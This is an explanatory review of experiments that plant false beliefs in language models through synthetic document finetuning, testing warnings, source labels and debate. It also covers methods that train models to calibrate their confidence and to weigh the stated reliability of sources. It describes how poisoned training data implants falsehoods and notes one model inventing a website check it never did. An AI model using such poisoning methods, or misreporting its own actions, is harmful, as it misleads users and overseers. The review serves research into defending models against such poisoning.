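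Debate rarely worked either. Claude 4 Sonnet argued against each claim over four turns, and the finetuned models mostly kept their position, often citing details from the invented documents. But the opponent's arguments weren't always good. In the published debate about Kansas, it never told the finetuned model that voters had defeated the amendment. Instead, it argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law at once. A narrow margin doesn't contradict an immediate change in the law, so a reader who knew nothing about the vote might have stayed unconvinced too. In adversarial auditing, an opponent that attacks a story's coherence without finding better evidence may therefore achieve very little.

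When the researchers simulated a web search that returned a full account of the truth, the trained models' belief in the planted claims fell substantially. But when the simulated search returned the false account to the original model, that model accepted most kinds of false claim about as readily as the trained models had accepted the truth. The models were following whatever they had just read, so the results show that they can be corrected, but not that they can tell true accounts from false ones.

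Slocum and colleagues tried four ways of making a model reason for longer, and none consistently reduced its belief in planted false claims. They planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and prompted it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else. The reasoning ran to about 1,200 tokens at most. The model switched between the true and the false claim in at most 10% of its reasoning. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still recommended 450°F.

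The researchers suggest that reasoning training hasn't rewarded models for questioning firmly held beliefs. Developers could change that, and models from late 2026 may already be better at it. Greater size alone didn't help in their tests. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the planted claims at least as much as smaller ones.

### Who seems to have written the documents

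Slocum and colleagues tested whether a source's reputation affects how much a model learns by having Claude make small changes to the finished documents. One version attributed everything to real, well-known people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation. Belief was about the same in all three.

A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words. This lowered belief on some tests, particularly one in which the model read two full accounts, one true and one false, and chose the more likely. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, because the rewriting also made the documents more generic. The accounts in that test were also very technical, so they may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain language.

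These results seem to conflict with the work on implicit meta-learning, in which a tag's record changed how much a model learned. But that work gave the model a reason to distrust one tag, while nothing in the training here showed that a famous university was more reliable than an invented one. The versions compared Stanford, a plausible institute that doesn't exist, and no source. None used a source with a bad reputation, so we don't know from this comparison whether a model would learn less from a known hoax site.

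The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of source reputation. Models usually adopted the planted belief after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. If a model learned only a tenth as much from each anonymous document, 40,000 of them would still have the effect of about 4,000 ordinary ones, which could be enough to plant the claim. The experiment is good evidence that citing respected institutions adds little when a large number of documents all make the same claim, but weaker evidence about a claim that appears on a few dozen pages, where each source's reputation might matter more.

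### Warnings on the documents

A more direct way to encourage doubt is to tell the model during training that a document is false. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a sentence saying that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also summarised the invented account and said which parts were untrue. They then tested the models without any warning.

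| Warning during training | Effect on egregious claims | Effect on more plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document saying it is false | Less belief | Little or none |
| The same sentence plus a list of the false parts | Less belief | Little or none |
| A notice of falsehood inside example chats | Less belief | None |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend the claim is true | Belief prevented | Much less belief when the model compared both accounts, but not full prevention |
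| An instruction to pretend, in the system prompt of example chats | Belief prevented | Belief prevented |

A more conspicuous notice, which called each document a fake from "Makebelievistan", also failed to stop the model from learning claims outside the egregious class. Yet the model could understand the warnings. When the researchers showed it a document with a warning and asked whether to trust it, the model easily recognised that the document was false.

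This happens partly because the model still has to predict the rest of the document after the warning, and it does this better if it learns the claim. It could instead learn that the claim appears only in documents with a warning, and keep its ordinary answers unchanged, but this would not lower the loss on those documents any further. In the experiment with aliases, the words "is not" were similarly unreliable.

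Only one arrangement prevented belief across all the classes tested. The researchers trained the model on example chats whose system prompt listed the false facts and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the system prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suspect that training changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual, truthful way of answering, though they didn't test this directly. Neither the chat format nor the instruction to pretend can be the whole cause, because a plain notice in chats had little effect and the instruction worked less well in documents.

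These results are discouraging for a developer who wants to keep false pages in the corpus and attach a note to each. The note should help somewhat with a crude hoax, but the results suggest it may do almost nothing for a plausible lie, where help matters most, if the text below it is repeated often enough. Turning every false page into a chat in which the model knowingly plays a role might work better, but someone would first have to identify the false pages, and it would then be simpler to remove them.

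General knowledge of the method didn't reduce belief in the planted claims either. The researchers tested this by training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained synthetic document finetuning, and then planting the claims. Adding the post to the system prompt of models that already believed the claims also made no difference.

### Claims the model already found unlikely

The best predictor of whether the model would believe a claim after training was the probability it assigned to the claim beforehand. The researchers gave the original model questions with one true and one false option, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. For most of their measures of belief after training, this log-probability gave an r² near 0.6, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation among the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from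 1 to 10, were less accurate predictors.

Ordinary training therefore does include a kind of doubt, but its strength depends mostly on the claim. It works best against falsehoods that almost nobody would believe. More training can also weaken it. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make colleagues skip parts of their code. The model accepted this claim in 80% of the answers that took a side after training on 40,000 different documents, compared with 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

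Resistance to unlikely claims is a reasonable default, since most claims that contradict basic physics are wrong. But it would also slow a model's learning of surprising truths, such as Marshall and Warren's account of stomach ulcers. To measure discernment, an experimenter could plant true and false claims that the model rates as equally unlikely, and check whether it accepts more of the true ones. These experiments instead included true claims so that the probes would not treat signs of synthetic text as signs of falsehood.

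### Mixing true and false versions

In the experiments so far, every document about a claim supported it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when training documents contradict each other. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 52 facts, they wrote a plausible wrong answer, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal. They then continued pretraining the models on texts that gave either the right or the wrong answer, in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias, social media and academic prose.

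| Share of training texts with the wrong answer | Share of the model's answers that were the planted wrong one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The ranges cover the different model sizes. The paper's abstract gives over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that figure only at 90%. About 25% to 35% of answers usually matched neither option, so in the evenly mixed corpus the correct answer was probably still modestly more common than the false one, possibly because of what the models had learned before.

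Churina and colleagues argue that false text replaced one belief with another and didn't make the models unsure, since the share of answers that matched neither option stayed about the same. But that share is a poor measure of uncertainty. A model that gives "cheetah" and "tiger" equal probabilities will still usually name one of them when asked. They also compared the two probabilities directly, using

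ΔLL = log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

which is 0 when the answers are equally probable and about 2.2 when the correct one is nine times as probable. A credence that fell from 90% to 55% would be a large change, but their count of flipped beliefs records only whether ΔLL is above or below zero.

The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. Recording only which answer is more probable could make a gradual change look sudden, because each fact flips at the moment its two answers become equally probable. Even so, a developer who checks only the model's preferred answer might see no warning before it changes. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The batch size in the paper implies at most about a million tokens for those steps, although the researchers' own estimate is nearer 100,000.

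Concrete and well-known facts changed most, while specialised ones were more stable. This seems to contradict the other experiment's finding that egregious falsehoods are hardest to plant. One possible explanation is that being connected to many other facts protects a fact more than being well known does. The claim that a tiger outruns a cheetah conflicts with few other facts, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity would change the orbit of every planet.

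The training also damaged the models in ways that ordinary pretraining wouldn't. The corpus contained only the test facts, and scores on a benchmark of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. A control without false text lowered them only modestly. Early in training, the models could give fluent but false reasons for their new answers. Later they kept the answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition. The results are reasonable evidence that repeated false text can overwrite a known fact, but the exact percentages depend on a very unusual corpus.

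### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

A false claim does more harm if it changes the model's answers to related questions. *Layer of Truth* reports that the planted answers carried over only partly to Russian, where the models more often gave neither the correct nor the planted answer. Transfer across languages was fuller in the Llama experiments, possibly because the documents were more varied, the model was larger, or both.

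*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examined how a planted claim spreads to related beliefs in two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a probe to estimate the models' credence in the claim and in 20 statements that the claim should make more likely. For instance, if astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons in 2025.

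The 3-billion-parameter model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction for all three planted claims. The larger model did so clearly for only one, the claim that arithmetic gives different results in different places. Training on false baking instructions raised its credence in them by 0.38 but lowered its average credence in the related statements by 0.02. Its unrelated beliefs also changed less than the smaller model's. The larger model may have limited the false claims' effect on its other beliefs, or it may have failed to infer what the claims implied.

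The same study checked whether planting a falsehood made models worse at telling simple truths from simple falsehoods. The figures are the probe's average credence:

| Further training on | 3B, true statements | 3B, false statements | 8B, true statements | 8B, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| False baking instructions | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
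| An invented dwarf planet | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Arithmetic that varies by place | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Dialogues about booking trips | not run | not run | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary assistant chats | not run | not run | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maths problems | not run | not run | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In both models, the gap in credence between true and false statements shrank after training on each false claim. The smaller model gave false statements more credence, while the larger model gave true statements less, which looks more like general skepticism than gullibility.

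It isn't clear that falsehood caused either change. Genuine maths problems shrank the larger model's gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false claims, so unfamiliar text may be enough to cause the effect. None of the controls used synthetic documents about a true claim, which would be the closest comparison. Related beliefs that started with very high or very low credence moved most. But a credence near 0 has little room to move except up, and noise in the probe would produce some of the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that strong beliefs are fragile.

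Attitudes may spread less than specific facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the models' sentiment on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. Training on conversations containing political opinions did affect a practical task. The cake experiment may have had a different result partly because code for an oven has to include a temperature, while a model can complete most tasks without taking a position on factory farming.

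### Training a readiness to believe

Each experiment in synthetic document finetuning plants a chosen claim, so it can't show whether a model has become more trusting in general. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* comes closer to testing this. In its main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in a special tag at the start. They then put new false claims in the tag. On simple questions, the model accepted these at a rate of 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

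A model can therefore learn to accept claims it has never seen, and the variety of claims in training matters. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, increasing the documents per claim from 100 to 500 helped only a little. Teaching doubt might likewise work better with thousands of different claims than with thousands of documents about a few. But the new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and what the model learned depended on the tag. It's also uncertain whether doubt is as easy to teach as belief.

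The model that relied on the tag accepted claims less firmly than models finetuned on a single planted claim. When a user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the model, the single-claim models kept to their claim more often.

The same researchers looked for signs of hidden disbelief with a tool that estimates which words a model's intermediate activity is leading towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared more strongly when it processed a false claim. A model with one planted claim showed no such reaction to that claim but still reacted to other falsehoods, so it seems it could still detect them. On another test, though, finetuning on single claims made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, including famous fictional places such as Hogwarts, so the damage extended beyond the planted claim.

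### How closely this resembles pretraining

Synthetic document finetuning uses the same loss as pretraining and text in the same general form. But it happens after the model has learned most of what it knows, and half of the documents concern one claim. The 20 million tokens about that claim would be one token in 500,000 in a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

Such concentrated training can make the planted topic surface where it isn't relevant, whereas facts from ordinary pretraining normally surface only when they are relevant. Without the tag and the added web pages, a model that had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked what to consider before a career in healthcare policy. The tag and web pages made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. In a smaller model finetuned without the tag, the researchers found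 traces of the planted topic in its internal activity even when it processed unrelated web text.

The finetuning data also contained nothing that contradicted the planted documents. When a false claim appears on the web, other pages usually give the correct account, and some explain why the claim is wrong. *Layer of Truth* did include disagreement, but only in a corpus that consisted entirely of the disputed facts. None of these experiments combined a few false pages, a larger number of correct ones and a realistic amount of unrelated text.

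These differences probably make a claim easier to plant, which weakens any prediction that a model would learn the same claim from a few thousand pages in a huge corpus. But finetuning is harder in one respect, because the finetuned Llama had to replace an answer it already had, while a model in pretraining can be trained on a falsehood before it has learned the truth.

These experiments more closely resemble a developer updating a finished model with recent text, especially if that text covers a data void that a hostile group has filled. The closest match is the set of false events from before the cutoff. The model had probably read some accurate reports about the Kansas vote, but the planted version still displaced them.

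## Experiments that train models to state their doubt

Slocum and colleagues could tell whether a model treated a planted claim as true or false, but not what probability it assigned to the claim. Other researchers train models to state that probability, or to decline to answer when it is low. This training mostly targets a model's own mistakes, such as an invented birthday or an algebra error. It is less clear whether it also makes a model doubt a falsehood it learned from its training text.

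Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They had a model answer a question, asked it whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, though this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on elementary maths problems, using its accuracy on each type of problem as the target confidence.

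### A reward for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only right answers, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

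where c is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 |

The model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability p that its answer matches the key. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, stating 0.5 earns 0.25 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.09. If the chance is 90%, stating 0.5 earns 0.65 and stating 0.9 earns 0.81. The average reward for stating p is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

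Other rewards for calibration can fail at this. When the researchers rewarded only accurate confidence, without the first c in the formula, the model learned to give empty answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. A logarithmic penalty has a similar weakness. If a model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model can get a higher reward by giving, with zero confidence, an answer that has no chance of being right. A model trained with this penalty did so almost every time in a simple guessing game, but the problem didn't appear when the researchers used it on real questions.

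The proof behind RLCR shows which behaviour earns the most reward from a given answer key. It does not show that training will produce this behaviour, or that the model will keep to it on other kinds of question. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a university news article, overstates the proof by describing it as a guarantee that models will be accurate and well calibrated.

### From supplied passages to memory

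The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions usually require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both necessary paragraphs, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model had to learn to notice when evidence was missing. The researchers then tested it on new HotpotQA questions, with both necessary paragraphs present, and on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

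They measured *expected calibration error* (lower is better), which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six unseen datasets | Calibration error on six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
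| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the unseen datasets, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the calibration error. RLCR also made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 50%, the same as chance, after ordinary reinforcement learning.

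Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on the unseen datasets from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without writing an analysis and 0.21 with one.

HotpotQA supplies passages, so the fairest tests of doubt about memory are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, where the model gets only a question. CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, also has no passages. The results on these three datasets were very different:

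| Unseen dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR calibration error | Calibration error after ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The RLCR model was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA. The errors imply that its average confidence was around 46% and 61% respectively, although its accuracy on the two differed by 79 percentage points. On held-out questions with the same mix of missing paragraphs as its training set, it was right 44% of the time, so it may have learned partly that about half of its answers are wrong. That would look like calibrated skepticism on questions of medium difficulty, but it is closer to blanket skepticism on easy ones.

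It must have learned more than this, because on both datasets it still tended to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also point out that the ordinarily trained model did well on CommonsenseQA by luck. It stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, and most of its answers on this dataset happened to be right.

The RLCR model's stated reasons for doubt may be less reliable than its confidence score. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, while the ordinarily trained model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's low score was useful, but its analysis also claimed that the awarding society's website didn't list the winner, when the model hadn't looked at any website.

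### Choosing when to answer

When a model states its confidence, users can decide how much risk to accept. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, began with a suggestion from Kalai and colleagues to put the user's required confidence in the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

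Training with random thresholds didn't work well. The model's refusals barely changed with the number in the prompt, and it refused too often even when mistakes cost nothing. The researchers instead had the model state a confidence, and withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. They then rescaled the points and averaged the reward over every threshold from 0 to 1. The result is

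2qc − q² = c − (q − c)²

which is the RLCR reward. The same formula therefore trains a model to serve users with every level of tolerance for error, as long as those levels are evenly spread.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on maths problems. On a set of 100 very hard problems, its Brier score was 0.161, against 0.518 for a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and it solved slightly more of them. They then tested it on the factual questions in SimpleQA. It was right only 5.8% of the time, but the chance that it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one was 70%, up from 56% before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

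The model learned something general about which answers to trust more, but not how much to trust them. This is a weaker claim than Wu, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge. An error of 0.46 means that the model stated about 50% confidence on average in answers that were nearly always wrong. It could have done far better on this measure by stating 6% every time.

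A model can also be well calibrated on its training topic but poorly calibrated on a new one. In another version, the researchers took confidence from the critic, a part of the training system that predicts the reward. The critic had the lowest calibration error on the hard maths problems, at 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67, higher than that of the model that stated its confidence in words.

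Being able to flag one weak sentence in an otherwise sound answer would help a model doubt its training text. The same researchers trained models to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, and compared the lowest confidence with whether the final answer was right. The chance that a model gave a right step higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 62% to 79%, even though the training included no labels showing which steps were wrong.

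### Skepticism tokens and artificial uncertainty

An earlier method, *LaMsS* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), marks every token that a model reads or writes with a level of doubt. It adds ten *skepticism tokens*, for levels 0 to 9, to the vocabulary of Qwen2-7B, and places one after each ordinary token. The lower the probability that the original model gave the ordinary token, the higher the level. In the paper's examples, each additional level means a tenfold drop in probability.

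Training has two stages:

1. Continue pretraining on about 8 billion tokens of books, Wikipedia, film subtitles and scientific abstracts, so that the model learns to predict both the next word and the doubt that belongs to it.
2. Finetune the model on questions and answers, followed by a question about whether it is sure. The training answer is "Sure" if the model's probability for its response was above 0.5, and "Unsure" otherwise.

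The first stage teaches the model to recognise surprising text, whether or not it is false. In "the capital of France", "France" gets a doubt level of 2 because many other places could have followed. In "the capital of pigeon", "pigeon" gets a 4. In the knuckle example, the false "yes" has a probability of 70% and the true "no" has 30%, so both get level 0. A true but unfamiliar claim can easily get a higher level than a popular myth.

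The researchers compared LaMsS with ordinary finetuning on the same questions and with R-tuning, an earlier method that teaches a model to admit uncertainty on questions it gets wrong. These are the results on out-of-domain questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam:

| | Ordinary finetuning | R-tuning | LaMsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, trained on MMLU alone | 58.9% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
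| Accuracy on questions it chose to answer, trained on MMLU alone | 69.1% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, trained on several datasets | 59.1% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy on questions it chose to answer, trained on several datasets | 69.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

LaMsS was better at ranking its answers, but when it could decline questions, the answers it gave were no more accurate. Either it declined few questions or it became worse at answering them. The paper also reports gains on ParaRel, an out-of-domain set of simple factual questions, but the ranking and accuracy figures are identical to those for HotpotQA, which looks like a copying error.

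The skepticism tokens may contribute little to LaMsS's performance. LaMsS takes its final confidence from the answer to "are you sure?", not from the tokens in the response. When Wu, Wang and colleagues averaged those tokens instead, the ranking figure on out-of-domain MMLU questions fell from 72.3% to 53.5%, barely above chance. Skipping the first stage lowered it only to 69.5%.

All of these methods need examples on which the model is unsure, which become harder to find as models improve. Hager, Zeng and Andrews, in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, get around this by making a model artificially uncertain about very easy questions. They train probes to recognise that state, then use them on the original model. These probes were notably better calibrated on hard questions than probes trained without artificial uncertainty, and lost little on easy ones. But a probe that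 recognises uncertainty will probably miss a myth that the model firmly believes.

### Beliefs that survive misleading context

A model can give the same answer every time and still be easily misled into changing it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the conversation agreed on that answer.

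The researchers suspected that a belief is sturdier when the model also knows the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each, and defined *neighbourhood consistency* as

S = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

where f is how often the model answers the main question correctly and f₁ to fₘ are the same figures for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right, but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 0.6.

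They then tested facts that the model had answered with perfect consistency. In one set of tests, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a similar but irrelevant person. Accuracy fell less for the 35% of facts with the highest scores than for the 35% with the lowest:

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high scores | Fall in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
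| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Asking the models to reconsider their first answer usually reduced the damage, but having them reason step by step before answering had mixed effects. In the experiments with planted claims, asking a model to reconsider did little, perhaps because those falsehoods were in the model's weights rather than its prompt.

Xu and colleagues also tried to teach more robust beliefs. They finetuned Qwen2.5 32B on 100 facts it hadn't known. They then trained one copy of the model, which saw each question after related or irrelevant text, to match the answers of another copy that saw only the question. The trained copy got 93% of the new facts right, and 61% when the context was misleading. Finetuning only on reworded questions and answers gave 92% and 31%.

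Making a belief sturdier helps only if the belief is true. The researchers tested how well correct answers survive bad context, and they warn that their training could also make a model keep a false belief despite good evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that a full account of the truth usually corrected a planted claim, but this might not work on a model trained to ignore context. Using the score also requires knowing the truth beforehand, because it counts only correct answers. If it measured agreement among answers instead, a detailed and coherent falsehood would score highly.

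### When the answer key shares the error

Most of these methods grade answers against a key, and the key can be wrong. Suppose that the person who compiled it relied on the same web pages as the model, and it says that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Pretraining left the model with 70% credence in this, because 30 of the 100 pages disagreed. RLCR then gives these rewards:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Marked as | Reward |
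|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (false) | 0.70 | Right | 0.91 |
| Yes (false) | 0.95 | Right | 0.9975 |
| No (true) | 0.30 | Wrong | −0.09 |
| No (true) | 0.95 | Wrong | −0.9025 |

The model receives the highest reward when it repeats the myth with full confidence, so training removes the doubt that the 30 correct pages had left. Its calibration would appear to improve if it were tested against the same answer key.

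In effect, the model learns to estimate how likely its answer is to match the key. Even when the key is right, an accurate confidence has to allow for the key's wording as well as the facts. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the key gives "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Because the training accepted only exact matches, this answer would have counted as wrong.

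LaMsS avoids part of this problem, since its "Sure" and "Unsure" labels come from the model's own probabilities. But the myth still affects those labels, even without an answer key. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, which is above the threshold of 0.5, the second stage would train it to answer "Sure".

How much this matters depends on whether the key and the corpus contain the same mistakes. A program can check the answers to maths problems, and experts can write a key without relying on what most web pages say. If the key's answer in the knuckle example is "no", answering "yes" with 70% confidence earns −0.49, and the model learns something that its corpus didn't teach it. If the corpus misleads a model on 100 training questions and the key repeats 20 of those errors, training teaches the model to doubt its answers to 80 questions and to be wrongly confident on 20, which is probably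 still worthwhile. The balance would be worse if a hostile group had written most of the pages on a topic, because a person compiling the key would probably find the same pages.

### A general habit of checking

A defender of these methods can reply that a model doesn't need a correct answer key for every myth. If training teaches it to check its answers for possible errors, it may also check claims that nobody graded. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR carried over to new datasets partly because the model had practiced reasoning about uncertainty. They also suggest that it helped that the model's confidence had to keep adjusting as its answers improved during training, and that the same model learned both to answer and to judge its answers.

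The transfer tests partly support this reply. RLCR improved a model's confidence estimates about remembered facts after training on questions with passages, and training on maths problems improved another model's ranking of factual answers. Both tests used a new topic and a new kind of question, so neither model could have passed by memorising which claims to reject.

But these tests mostly show that a model can learn to detect gaps in its knowledge. For example, the model probably had no firm memory of the oceanography prize winner's name. With a popular myth, however, the model has learned a clear answer and may give it every time. To doubt the myth, it would have to detect that many pages repeat the claim without evidence, or that careful sources reject it, and nothing in the training described here specifically rewards that.

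These papers do not test models on popular myths. A suitable test would use misconceptions absent from the training questions and an answer key checked by experts, such as TruthfulQA's. It would also need true claims that sound as unlikely as the misconceptions, because the RLCR model had low confidence on CommonsenseQA.

Researchers could test the objection about shared errors directly by putting known falsehoods into the answer key for some training questions and checking whether the model becomes more confident in other myths. They could also plant a false claim in a model before RLCR, leave that claim out of the RLCR questions, and see whether the model's confidence in it falls.

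The training questions also don't vary who made a claim, so the results can't show how a model would treat a new source. The RLCR tests require a confidence with each answer, so they don't cover new tasks such as writing a summary or giving advice.

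## Experiments that tell a model how reliable a source is

The easiest way to make a model doubt a source is to describe the source in the prompt. Models seem to need some instruction. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models documents labelled with their sources, including fan fiction and unsigned manifestos, and asked for answers and summaries with little guidance. Even the strongest models of the time relied on the least reliable sources.

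A model that trusts a hoax site may not know that the site is unreliable, or it may know and fail to use that knowledge. Giving the source's accuracy as a number in the prompt rules out the first explanation. Because the claim is also in the prompt, these experiments test whether a model doubts text in its prompt rather than text it is trained on.

### The correct response to a stated accuracy

Suppose that a question has four options and that a source picks the right one with probability r. When it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. Now it names option B. If B is right, the source had probability r of naming it. If another option is right, B is one of three wrong options, so the probability was (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is

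r ÷ [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

When a source picks option B on a four-option question, a model should multiply its odds on B by a factor that depends on the source's reliability. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the factor is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 1 for a source at chance (25%), and 0 for a source that is never right. A model with no idea of the answer starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so a 90% source should raise its odds to 27 to 3, which is 90%. If the model already gave B a 50% chance, it should end at 96%. When a source is right less than 25% of the time, its choice is evidence against the option it picks.

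The correct multiplier doesn't depend on what the model thought beforehand, so an experimenter can use the same standard for every question.

### Nine stated accuracies

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, applied this standard to two small models that reason before answering, Qwen 3.5 2B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B. They used 200 questions per model from the MMLU exam and picked one option in each to promote, without regard to whether it was right. The prompt described a predictor that made errors in the way set out above, and then gave its choice. By running each question 200 times or more, with and without the hint, they estimated how much the hint changed the odds of the model choosing that option. The paper reports changes in the logarithm of the odds, which the table converts into multipliers:

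| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 5.4 | 17 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |
| 99% | 297 | 7.0 | 74 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 8.2 | 82 |

Both models chose the predictor's option more often with the hint than without it, at every stated accuracy. Even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right, Gemma chose the predictor's option 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, up from 49% without a hint.

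Too much trust is only half of the problem. Gemma barely responded to the number, so it gave a useless predictor far too much weight and an excellent one far too little. Qwen was about right at 95%, but mostly because it gave every predictor a lot of weight. Between 5% and 95%, the correct multiplier grows 361-fold, while Qwen's grew about fourfold and Gemma's by half. (The measured values at the top of the range are probably too low, because an option that the model already picks in every run can't register a further rise.)

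### Negations, malicious sources and warnings

The models could move away from an option when the prompt contained an explicit denial. On a larger set of 800 questions per model, a sentence saying that a professor thought the answer was *not* B divided the odds of B by about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. So the trouble with the 5% predictor was that the models didn't infer that a choice by someone who is nearly always wrong is evidence against that option.

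Guo and colleagues also varied who gave the hint. A hint from a professor multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma, while one from the user's dog multiplied them by 11 and 8. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the multiplier fell to about 1.5 in both models. This is much better than the response to the dog, but the multiplier should be below 1, since someone trying to mislead should rarely name the right answer.

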